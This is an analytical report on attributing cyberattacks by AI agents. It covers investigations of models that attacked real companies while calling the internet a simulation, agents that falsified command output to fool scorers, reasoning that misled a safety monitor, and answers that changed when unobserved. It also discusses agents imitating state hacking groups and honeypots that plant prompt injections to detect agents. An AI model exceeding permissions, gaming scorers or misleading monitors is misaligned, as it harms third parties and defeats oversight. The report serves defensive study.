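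An outside investigator would probably have misread what Mythos 5 did. It published its package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, from an account with a throwaway email address, which a criminal might use to hide their identity. The transcript shows it had first tried ordinary email providers and failed because it had no phone number. It also tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, which suggests financial crime, but the money was for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages automatically, so a list of the victims would have suggested a campaign against the security industry.

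### Testing whether it was a mistake

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation, so the models seemed to have attacked real companies by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements alone.

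To test the explanation, its researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for the internal research model were 66% and 31%. Both models could therefore recognise much of the evidence in isolation, but interpreted it differently during a task.

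The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

Anthropic calls Mythos 5's behavior biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. This falls between an honest mistake and a plain lie. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, but it gave contradictory answers when they pressed it about the risk of harm.

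### Replaying an incident with changed facts

Anthropic also looked for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The researchers took a transcript up to a chosen moment, changed one fact and let the model continue from there many times. They then counted how often it still took the harmful action, a test that nobody can run on a human suspect.

The clearest result came from Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company's website in about 69% of replays of the unchanged transcript. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the website refusing access reduced it to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read the site. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model's behavior therefore depended on whether it had permission,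 not on whether the company was real. The original transcript could not have shown this, because the model almost never mentioned permission in its reasoning.

The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. When it was about to choose its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. A plain statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload instead. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

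Replays can also show that a model's apparent restraint was partly luck. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four steps of losing its target in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the test program prevented it.

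The replays start from a record that may already contain harmful actions, which the model may simply continue, and in longer replays another model invents the responses of the outside systems. Because of these limits, Anthropic also ran new simulated tests from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. But the newer models did so only when they correctly described the setting as simulated in their reasoning.

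The researchers also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that they had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the released Claude models they tested did. This fits OpenAI's view that rewarding such shortcuts in training contributed to the real attack.

Replays require the model as well as its records. Greenblatt and colleagues could not run replays on OpenAI's deactivated research model, and most victims would need the provider's help. But if an attacker used an open-weight model and left its logs on an exposed server, an investigator could download the same model and try a replay.

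### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

A model's chain of thought can omit what influenced an action, and it can also mislead readers. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as not real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A human investigator could make the same error, so it would be better to examine the actions before reading the model's explanation of them.

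Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of what they had done. It also used tools that describe a model's internal activity in words to look for doubts that the models' reasoning had left out. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, a tool produced a description suggesting that the system was real. These tools sometimes produce made-up details, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. An easier result to interpret is that the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read. This increase is modest, but it matters because an honest report should not depend on who will read it.

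Greenblatt and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which OpenAI's agents had falsified the results of their own commands. In some, the transcript recorded one command while a different one ran. These were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they hoped to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The researchers could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the two reports may be describing different logs. Either way, investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent could not reach, such as the victim's own.

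The agents apparently did not try to falsify their chains of thought, which is a reason to give those records some weight. The chains of thought deserve the most weight where other evidence supports them. For example, the agents' interest in the scorer appears in both their private reasoning and their messages to other agents, and it explains work that would have been pointless if they were only trying to get an answer.

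Both investigations also depended on the companies concerned. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it benefits from concluding that the incidents did not involve a new kind of failure and are unlikely to recur in ordinary use. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case. It also admitted that it had probably made the model worse by leaving out some of its safety training. METR had agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to transcripts and staff, but had not yet reported when Anthropic published its assessment.

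Greenblatt and colleagues were more independent, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Anthropic also used language models to classify much of its evidence. Human reviewers could check only samples, so the percentages in both reports are less exact than they look.

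### Three meanings of "intent"

Intent in these cases can mean the operator's purpose, the task as the operator gave it, or the goal the model pursued. OpenAI's purpose was to measure how well its models could attack software. The task was to exploit one specified flaw, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about the scorer. In the GTG-1002 case, the operators' purpose was espionage, but they presented the task to Claude as defensive security testing.

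Suppose a shipyard's purchasing manager gives an agent a table comparing cooling pumps and tells it to fill in every cell. The program that runs the agent accepts only a complete table. One pump maker does not publish a pressure rating. The agent finds an employee's password exposed online, uses it to enter the company's archive, and copies the drawings that contain the figure. In the pump maker's logs, this looks like someone using a stolen password to take a naval design.

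| Meaning of "intent" | In this case | Best evidence | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's purpose | To choose a pump to buy | The manager's emails, and what the shipyard did with the drawings | Whether to treat the theft as espionage |
| The task as given | To fill in every cell, with no limit on sources | The saved instructions and the agent's permissions | Who was careless, and what the shipyard must change |
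| The goal the model pursued | To get the table accepted | The transcript and replays | How to stop the agent, and who else may be a victim |

If the manager only wanted to compare pumps, the police have no reason to look for a foreign navy. The pump maker can ask the shipyard to delete the drawings and pay for the damage. But if the manager wanted the drawings all along and used the table as a pretext, the instructions, the transcript and the results of any replay could be the same. Only evidence about people, such as who opened the drawings and whom they sent them to, could show what the manager intended.

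The wording of the task affects how the parties share the blame. If the manager had written "use public sources only", the shipyard would have a better defence, and the pump maker might blame the company that built the agent. If the manager left that line out, investigators could replay the task with it added. If the agent then stopped at the password, a clearer instruction would probably have prevented the theft. If it continued, better instructions would not be enough, and the shipyard would need to restrict the agent's access.

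Once the pump maker knows the model's goal, it can act before anyone has settled the other two questions. Changing the password may not be enough, because the agent may look for another way in while a cell in its table is still empty. The shipyard therefore has to stop the run. Any other manufacturer whose figures were missing from the table when the agent started should also check its logs, even if it has never made anything for a navy.

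## An experiment in which AI agents imitated five state hacking groups

Investigators who cannot see an agent's records have to judge it by how it behaved on the victim's network. An operator could exploit this by telling an agent to behave like a known hacking group. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents can follow such an instruction. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that pursues chosen targets over long periods, usually for a state.) The paper's subtitle, "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", overstates its results.

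### Five profiles and two networks

Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in all 20 runs. Before each run, the researchers gave it a several-page profile of one group, based on the group's public ATT&CK entry. The profile assigned the agent the group's identity, described how the group usually operated and listed its preferred techniques, with example commands. On each network, the operator's message, the tools and the starting point were the same for every group.

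APT28 and APT44 (Sandworm) are separate units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. APT29 (Midnight Blizzard) belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. APT41 is a Chinese group that spies for the state and also steals for profit. The fifth profile was of North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The agents attacked two practice networks. The enterprise network imitated a technology company, with about 20 machines and few internal barriers. The military network had about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, with much stronger barriers. An AI defender started work half an hour before each attack. In half the runs the defender was another copy of Opus 4.6, and in the rest it was alias2-mini, a smaller model from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. There was one run for each combination of profile, network and defender.

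All 10 enterprise runs ended in a compromise, with between two and twelve machines taken over. All 10 military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This split depends partly on how the researchers classified two runs, one on each network, in which the APT44 agent took over two machines. They counted the enterprise run as a compromise, although their criteria required domain-level control or at least three machines. They counted the military run as a defence because the agent broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

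An attacker who gets further leaves more behaviour to examine for attribution. The agents used 16 to 41 techniques per run on the enterprise network and 3 to 24 on the military one.

### Alike at the start, different later

Every agent, whatever its profile, began by scanning for machines, checking which services they offered and trying to guess passwords. Balassone and colleagues conclude that a defender who saw only these steps could not tell one group from another. In the enterprise runs, the agents later started to follow their profiles. The paper's examples are logging in with stolen password hashes for APT28, tricking a server into handing over account data for APT29, and altering login software to capture passwords for APT41.

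These findings are compatible because a profile can influence an agent only when the agent has a real choice. An agent outside an unfamiliar network has to find out what is there, and the same model with the same tools will probably do that the same way each time. Once inside, the agent has several ways to continue, and the profile may determine which one it takes. A well-defended victim sees only the opening steps, so it may learn the least about its attacker.

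The two findings would affect analysts differently, however. An analyst would have no suspect if all agents behaved alike, but might blame the wrong group if an agent imitated one well. The paper's abstract stresses imitation and describes the agents' behaviour as close enough "to be plausibly mistaken for the real groups". But Balassone and colleagues write in their discussion that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", and that defenders cannot tell the groups apart "not because the emulation is too good, but because it is too generic".

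The later differences are also weaker than the summary suggests, because each of the three examples appeared under at least one other profile. According to the paper's tables, agents with the APT41, APT44 and Lazarus profiles also logged in with stolen hashes, an APT44 agent obtained account data by the method the paper associates with APT29, and an APT28 agent altered login software. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much two APT28 attacks would have differed by chance. The APT29 agent used 31 techniques against one enterprise defender and 16 against the other.

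The experiment had no human attackers, so the agents' shared opening does not show that agents are more alike than people. Five human teams with the same tools and starting point might also have begun by scanning.

### What the match figures measure

To see how well the agents imitated their groups, the researchers listed the techniques the agents used in the enterprise runs and counted how many appeared in each group's official profile. The totals seem to combine each group's two enterprise runs.

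| Group imitated | Techniques used | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

These shares measure precision, which is how much of what the agents did fits the profile. An agent can score well by using common techniques from a long list, even if it reproduces little of the profile. By the paper's count, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the profile's techniques that could have been used on these networks.

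The lists were long partly because the researchers included techniques that ATT&CK connects to a group only through software the group has used. The agents' instructions also came from the same ATT&CK entries that the researchers used for scoring. The experiment had no run without a profile, which would have shown how much of the match came from the instructions and how much any competent attacker would have achieved.

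The most important missing figure is how well each run matched the other four groups. If an APT28 agent matched APT28 at 71%, that would help distinguish APT28 from APT41 if the agent matched APT41 at 30%, but it wouldn't if the agent matched APT41 at about 70% too.

The paper's appendix lists the techniques in each profile, so readers can partly check whether one group's runs also match another group's profile. About a dozen techniques, such as running PowerShell commands and finding passwords in files, are in all five profiles, and the agents used them under every profile. More than 20 of the 32 techniques that matched APT28 are also in APT41's profile. The APT28 runs would have matched APT41 on nearly half of their techniques, even if none of the other 13 techniques they used fits APT41. That is not far below the 55% that the Lazarus runs scored against Lazarus's own profile.

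The scoring may also have exaggerated how closely the agents resembled their assigned groups. A language model drafted each list of techniques from the logs, and a person then checked it. The paper does not mention hiding the assigned group from the model or the person, so this information may have biased the lists.

### Whether anyone would have been misled

Balassone and colleagues inferred from the match figures that somebody could mistake the agents for the real groups. The experiment did not test this, because no analysts took part and the AI defenders had instructions to protect the network but did not have to name the attacker.

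An analyst would have looked at more than a list of techniques. None of the agents gained access through phishing, wrote custom malware, encrypted its control channel or removed its traces. An agent imitating APT29 sent phishing emails in one military run, but the emails did not work.

The APT29 result shows how much a technique list can miss. The APT29 runs had the highest match of all, and their profile described a group that stays hidden for months or years. Yet in one enterprise run, the defender detected the agent after about two hours because the agent was guessing passwords. The runs also lacked Lazarus's familiar false job offers and the destruction of data for which APT44 is best known.

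Some of these gaps may come from the design of the experiment. The agents started with a way in and had less than six hours, so they had little reason to use phishing or to stay hidden for long, and the results don't show that they are incapable of either. Still, an imitation can score 80% without the features that an experienced analyst would probably look for first.

All the attacks used one model, Opus 4.6, in one agent framework, so the similarities between them may come from the model or the framework. In eight of the 10 enterprise runs, for example, the agents took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines. No group's profile includes this behaviour. It may have been common because the networks came with preset passwords for the program, but repeated behaviour like this could also help investigators recognise the model. A preliminary trial with another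 framework produced similar match figures for APT28 and APT29. Two of the paper's authors belong to the group that developed that framework.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the result, although the paper declares no competing interests. Seven of the 11 work at Alias Robotics, which makes the main framework and alias2-mini. Another works at CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the practice networks. Evidence that agents can pass for state hackers makes the framework look more capable. This interest makes an independent replication more valuable, but it is no reason to reject the counts, many of which readers can check in the appendix.

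### How distinctive TTPs were before AI agents

Attribution by TTPs can collapse only if it worked reasonably well before. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that only 52 of the 152 groups (34%) in the version of ATT&CK it used had used a technique that the catalogue linked to no other group. Nearly half of the 152 had sent emails with malicious attachments.

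Some techniques appear unique to one group only because the records are incomplete. For example, APT28 was the only group linked to flooding a network with traffic to make it unavailable, though this is a common form of attack. Saha and colleagues then added Malpedia, a larger catalogue, bringing the total to 807 groups. Even when they also counted software and exploited vulnerabilities, 64% of the groups had nothing unique to them, partly because little is known about many of them.

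Groups were easier to tell apart by their software than by their techniques. In ATT&CK, 73% of groups had used malware that the catalogue linked to no other group. The agents in the imitation experiment used no custom malware, so they did not reproduce the kind of evidence that identifies groups best. Saha and colleagues also cite interviews with 15 experts on ransomware attribution, who relied more often on simple indicators such as domain names because they found TTPs too generic.

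Combinations of techniques may help identify an attacker more than single techniques do. For each pair of groups, Saha and colleagues divided the number of techniques both had used by the number either had used. The median was 0.06, so most pairs had little in common, although incomplete records would also lower this figure. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) likewise found that techniques one attacker tends to use together rarely occur together for another. About three quarters of these combinations belonged to a single attacker in its sample.

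The order and frequency of techniques also help identify a group. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) presents a method that compares both, and it identified groups better than the other methods tested. Balassone and colleagues compared only lists of techniques, so their figures would not show whether an agent used the right techniques in an order that the real group never would.

Even if TTPs became useless for naming attackers, defenders would still need to study them. *Advanced Persistent Threats* (Saha, 2025) reports that the security practitioners interviewed cared more about understanding an attacker's methods than about naming the group.

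### How much a TTP match is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what imitation does to evidence. Investigators start with the odds that a suspect is responsible, then multiply them by the strength of the new evidence:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the suspect did it ÷ chance of a match if someone else did it)

Suppose the investigators at the pump maker suspect a group called Tern. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before comparing TTPs, they put the probability that Tern is responsible at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Tern's attacks match its published profile 80% of the time, and attacks by other plausible groups match it 10% of the time. A match therefore multiplies the odds by 8, raising them to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

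If agents make Tern's methods easy to copy and other attackers match the profile 50% of the time, a match favours Tern's guilt by only 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. The odds that Tern is guilty become 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%, so the same evidence now leaves Tern more likely innocent than guilty.

Even if Tern is easy to copy, a fall this large requires other attackers to choose to copy it. If a copier matches the profile as often as Tern does, 57% of the other plausible attackers would have to be copying Tern.

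| Other attackers who copy Tern | Chance that another attacker matches | How far a match favours Tern | Probability that Tern did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8 to 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 17% | 4.7 to 1 | 54% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 2.9 to 1 | 42% |
| 57% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 29% |

Most criminals have little reason to pose as a particular intelligence service. Attackers would probably imitate a state group most often when blaming that state is useful and a detailed public profile makes the group easy to copy. A match with a group whose habits nobody has published should therefore keep more of its value as evidence. This gives analysts a reason to leave a few details out of their reports, although doing so makes their conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

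The evidence can also weaken without any deception. If Tern starts using ordinary agents and matches its old profile only 50% of the time, the same rate as others, the ratio is 1 to 1 and a match is no evidence that Tern was responsible. The generic behaviour in the experiment has this effect, whereas imitation makes innocent groups look guilty.

Other evidence can make up for the loss. If the investigators find a private server that is 20 times more likely to appear in an attack by Tern than in anyone else's, the odds that Tern was responsible rise from 0.4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. But they can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent. If one forger planted both the TTPs and the server, counting them separately would make the investigators far too confident.

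### The false flags of Olympic Destroyer

Olympic Destroyer, the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics, carried several false clues. It struck during the opening ceremony and took the event's website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. According to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, researchers had within days found features associated with attackers from China, Russia and North Korea. Talos discussed the main ones in its analysis of the malware that month.

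| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| A file name like those in malware used against a Bangladeshi bank | Lazarus | The names were public |
| A distinctive way of wiping large files | Lazarus | The method was public |
| 18.5% of its code in common with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | The tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function for generating encryption keys | APT10, another Chinese group | It was only one function, though known from no other group |
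| The way it spread and passed on stolen passwords | The makers of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017 | Other attackers could copy it or use the same tools |

The last clue pointed to the real attackers, if American prosecutors are correct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of the officers of writing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. But in February 2018 that clue looked no more reliable than the others, and Talos concluded that the available evidence did not allow a clear attribution.

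The most convincing false clue was the header that imitated Lazarus's code. Microsoft's development tools add this header to a program as a record of the tools used to build it. The one in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to a header from Lazarus malware and, SecurityWeek reported, appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database. The header was very rare, but that didn't stop someone from copying it.

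Kaspersky's researchers at first took the attack for another Lazarus operation, partly because the TTPs were similar. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, they examined the header again because the motive and other details of the attackers' methods did not fit. According to Securelist, the company's research site, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a version from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010, so somebody must have copied the header from another file.

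The researchers then found a second version of the wiping component, with a genuine header. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in the area. The attackers had apparently made it in a hurry and forgotten to forge its header.

Exposing the forgery removed the best reason to blame North Korea but did not identify the forger. *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (Greenberg, 2019) follows the researchers who tried to do that. One of them, Michael Matonis, linked the operation to infected documents and to infrastructure that attackers had used against Ukrainian targets nearly a year earlier. According to Greenberg, this convinced Matonis that Russia was responsible, although some of the other documents seemed to target Russian businesses.

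The British authorities later attributed the attack to a GRU unit "with high confidence", as Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reports. American prosecutors charged Russian officers from the same unit, and their indictment alleges that the attackers made the code look like Lazarus's work, according to Alston Privacy. The charges have not been proved in court. Analysts call the unit APT44, and both it and Lazarus were among the five groups that Balassone and colleagues had their agents imitate.

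### Whether an agent could forge the same evidence

An agent could probably copy a header, and might do it better than the attackers did in 2018. It could build the program with the old version of Visual Studio, so that the header matched the contents. It could also check every version before release, which might have prevented the mistake with the second file. *Synthetic APTs* offers no evidence that agents can do this, because its agents wrote no custom malware. Agents also make careless mistakes, and one published its operator's home directory.

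The experiment is more relevant to the methods that made Kaspersky's researchers suspicious. If Olympic Destroyer's makers had followed Lazarus's habits more closely, the researchers might have had less reason to re-examine the header. Agents can now easily add many techniques from a published profile. For now, their noisy password guessing and lack of concealment would still give an analyst reason for doubt.

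Infrastructure with a dated history is harder to forge. Even with an AI agent, an attacker cannot make a new server part of a Lazarus attack that defenders recorded a year earlier. But an agent could help an operator avoid leaving a genuine link between campaigns by setting up new servers for each one. Investigators might have had much more difficulty if the GRU's attackers had not reused their servers.

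An agent also cannot use its behaviour on a network to forge evidence from elsewhere, such as an intercepted conversation or a human source. Talos pointed out in 2018 that organisations with such evidence may be the least willing to share it. A false flag could therefore mislead private companies and the public for a long time, even if an intelligence agency knew from the start who was responsible.

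Agents may also help defenders find forgeries. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that agents could gather evidence, propose suspects with reasons and point out where the evidence is weak or contradictory. An agent could, for example, compare the header of every file in an investigation with the file's contents. Having agents choose the culprit is riskier. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, and a model that had learned the groups' public profiles might be especially easy to deceive by an attacker who copied one of those profiles.

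## Honeypots that tell AI agents from scripts and people

Investigators have to establish that the attacker was an AI agent before they can ask whose agent it was. They can rarely do this from ordinary logs, because fast commands may come from a script and slow ones from a person. At Hugging Face, the best evidence was the long record of the intruder's failures and changes of approach, which few victims could reconstruct.

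A honeypot is a decoy system that records what its visitors do. It makes AI agents easier to tell from scripts and people. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to log in to one, and its owner controls everything a visitor reads there. The owner can therefore show every visitor something that a script, a person and a language model would each handle differently.

### Palisade Research's two tests

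Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put honeypots of this kind online in late 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes servers that imitated poorly protected Linux machines open to remote login. The researchers ran them at 10 network addresses in various countries and gave them domain names that hinted at government defence work. They also listed the servers on Shodan and Censys, search engines that attackers use to find exposed machines.

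The first test was a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. Palisade put such text in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. In one message, Palisade addressed the "LLM" directly and asked it to enter a meaningless command before continuing its task. In another, it announced a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A script running a fixed list of commands would ignore both messages, while a model might read the second and type "Washington".

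The researchers chose the wording by testing it on their own hacking agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A message presented as an important request from the user worked better than a direct order to ignore previous instructions. If an agent obeyed, it received another message requesting its original instructions. Those would be valuable for attribution because the operator may have written them, but the test agents revealed them less readily.

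A curious person can also read and follow the planted text, so the second test was response time. Palisade's trial agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A person needs longer to read the message, think and type, and longer still to paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer. But response time does not separate agents from scripts, because most of the automated attacks on the honeypots also had response times under 1.7 seconds.

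| Visitor | Acts on the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Almost never | Usually |
| Person | Occasionally | Rarely |
| AI agent | If the model obeys it | Usually, in Palisade's trials |

### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible agents among them. One visitor obeyed the planted text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it did not reveal its instructions. Another obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. The researchers thought the second visitor was probably a person who happened to comply, but they could not rule out a slow agent.

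The honeypots stayed online after the paper. By the latest count on the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, which runs into December 2025, they had recorded 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which passed both tests. Six of the 14 appeared in the 8.5 million attempts after the paper. This is a slightly lower rate than before, but the numbers are too small to show a real decline.

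The 14 sessions may represent fewer than 14 visitors, since they came from only seven addresses. Two neighbouring addresses account for six sessions, and a third address for four more. None of those 10 sessions passed the timing test, so two persistent people or two slow agents could have produced most of the unconfirmed detections. The three confirmed sessions each came from a different address that appears only once.

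An agent detected on a honeypot also doesn't necessarily belong to a criminal. A student trying out a hacking agent on an exposed server would pass the same tests.

### The base rate

Palisade flagged eight visitors in 8,130,731 attempts, or about one in a million. If the planted text wrongly flagged just one in every million scripts and people, it would produce about eight false alarms over that many attempts, even if no agents visited. If eight real agents also visited and the test caught them all, half of its 16 flags would be wrong.

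The figure of eight is therefore good evidence only if the test's error rate is far below one in a million. Reworr and Volkov did not publish an error rate, and measuring one that low would take many millions of attempts whose true source the researchers already knew. The general relationship is:

share of flags that are right = (a × s) ÷ (a × s + f)

Here a is the number of agents per million attempts, s is the share of agents the test catches, and f is the number of false alarms per million attempts. When agents are rare, f matters far more than s.

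A second test helps by reducing f. Suppose that the timing test clears nine out of 10 visitors whom the planted text has wrongly flagged, and that neither test misses an agent. These are invented figures, but they show how much depends on how common agents are:

| Agents per million attempts | Flags that are right, planted text alone | Flags that are right, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
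| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

Using both tests works only if they fail for different reasons. They probably do for people, since someone who understands the planted text still can't type any faster. But a crude script might copy text from the banner and send it back, which could look like following the planted instructions. The script would also be fast, so the timing test would not rule it out as an agent.

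A question is safer than a command that a visitor can copy, because the answer does not appear on the screen. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives the example of asking what sound cats make.

The timing test removed 11 of Palisade's 14 candidates, which may have included slow agents as well as people. The limit of 1.7 seconds came from one generation of models, and the explainer gives a slightly lower figure of 1.5. The limit still fitted Unit 42's 2026 campaigns, where the agents' median was 1.4 seconds.

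Agents take longer to respond when they have more to write. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had agents attack decoys that demanded short written records before releasing credentials. In one run, an agent took about three to nine seconds to write each record. A test that classified any response slower than 1.7 seconds as human would have misclassified this agent, although no person could have composed a paragraph that quickly. A better timing test would account for how much the visitor wrote, but a person could still pass as an agent by pasting in text that a chatbot had prepared earlier.

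### Later honeypots and the signals they use

A security researcher used Beelzebub, an open-source program for building honeypots, to make a web decoy that relied more on behaviour. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the researcher planted instructions for AI agents in the decoy's pages and hid fake credentials in comments in the page code, which browsers don't display. Within hours, the decoy received 58 requests in 19 minutes through a single exit of Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses.

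The visitor picked the fake credentials out of the comments and changed its approach partway through. Its requests came from curl (a command-line tool), Python and what looked like a web browser. They arrived in bursts with pauses between them, a pattern the researcher called a "sawtooth". The requests averaged one every 20 seconds, which a person could manage, so the bursts are better evidence of an agent than the overall speed. An agent might produce them by sending a batch of requests and then pausing while the model generates its next step.

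This detection is plausible but unconfirmed. Many people share each Tor exit, so some of the apparent switching between tools could have come from different visitors. A person running a few short scripts might also produce bursts and pauses.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for use against AI agents. Most of them exploit weaknesses of language models other than prompt injection, such as their biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into pieces. Some techniques hide real assets from an agent or trap it in a loop. Others use fake credentials designed to attract a model, so anyone who uses one is probably an agent.

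Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested their defences on 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking competitions, and protected all of them. This is strong evidence that the techniques can stop agents, but the test did not measure how often they would mistake a script or a person for an agent. Eleven machines would also be far too few to detect an error rate of one in a million.

In April 2026, Cisco Talos demonstrated a honeypot that uses a language model to imitate a computer. A short program lets visitors in with a weak password and passes each command to ChatGPT, which is instructed to respond as a Linux system. The system can be presented as a smart fridge or as the computer of a junior engineer learning Python. Talos argues that an AI agent lacks the awareness to notice that such a system is fake, though a skilled person would soon see through the fridge.

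If Talos is right, staying in an absurd decoy would be a sign that an attacker is an AI agent. But Talos published only a demonstration, which involved no attackers and reported no results.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such decoys keep an agent engaged. Language models imitated 16 web applications, and agents with specific goals, such as changing an administrator's password, attacked them. The agents knew they might be facing a honeypot and could leave if they thought so. On average, they sent 78.5 requests to the decoys run by language models and 30.7 to simpler ones that followed fixed rules.

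The agents recognised the model-played decoys only 24% of the time on average, which supports Talos's argument. When they did, they often cited contradictory answers or slow replies. The decoys took a median of 3.3 to 13.7 seconds to respond, depending on the model. One agent, Gemini CLI, also mistook many real applications for decoys.

Longer visits give investigators more behaviour to study. But every attacker in the experiment was an agent, so the results do not show whether people would have left sooner. The length of a visit is therefore only a possible sign that an attacker is an agent.

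Decoys that pose as AI services provide the most direct signal. Some attackers run their agents on models that other organisations have left exposed, and an attacker who mistakes a decoy for one of these models sends the agent's instructions to the decoy's owner. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, captured one attacker's instructions this way. The attacker sent only test messages such as "hello", but in the accompanying instructions told the model that it had the fullest legal authority and that the target was a practice machine, a cover story much like GTG-1002's.

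This kind of decoy obtains what Palisade's further message was meant to extract, without using prompt injection. It catches only attackers who want free access to a model, but such attackers seem to be common. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to steal the credentials an organisation uses to connect to its AI providers.

### Agents that recognise the trap

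Palisade's first test depends on a model obeying instructions it finds on someone else's server, and developers have since trained models to resist such instructions. Pasquini and colleagues tried to get agents running on five models from 2026 to report which model they were, using a published injection of the type that had worked best for Palisade. In 30 runs, no agent gave its model's true name, and every agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack.

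The injection could still show that an agent was present. The agents sent 27 messages to the address named in the planted text, which a script would not have done, though the messages were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name. But in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers examined for signs of suspicion, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking and told their operators what they had found, so the defender would have detected the agent but also alerted its operator.

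Vero and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. When they told their decoys to try prompt injection on visitors that seemed to be AI agents, agents recognised the decoys 50% of the time, up from 24%, and the average visit fell to 49.1 requests. The decoys also tried injections on harmless test requests, which made them less like real applications.

Pasquini and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent to reveal information about itself to get what it is seeking. An agent that has to write a change record before it can collect a key takes this for ordinary bureaucracy. In their comparison, no agent treated the decoy's request for a model name as hostile during the attack. The same method can help identify the model once a defender knows that an agent is present.

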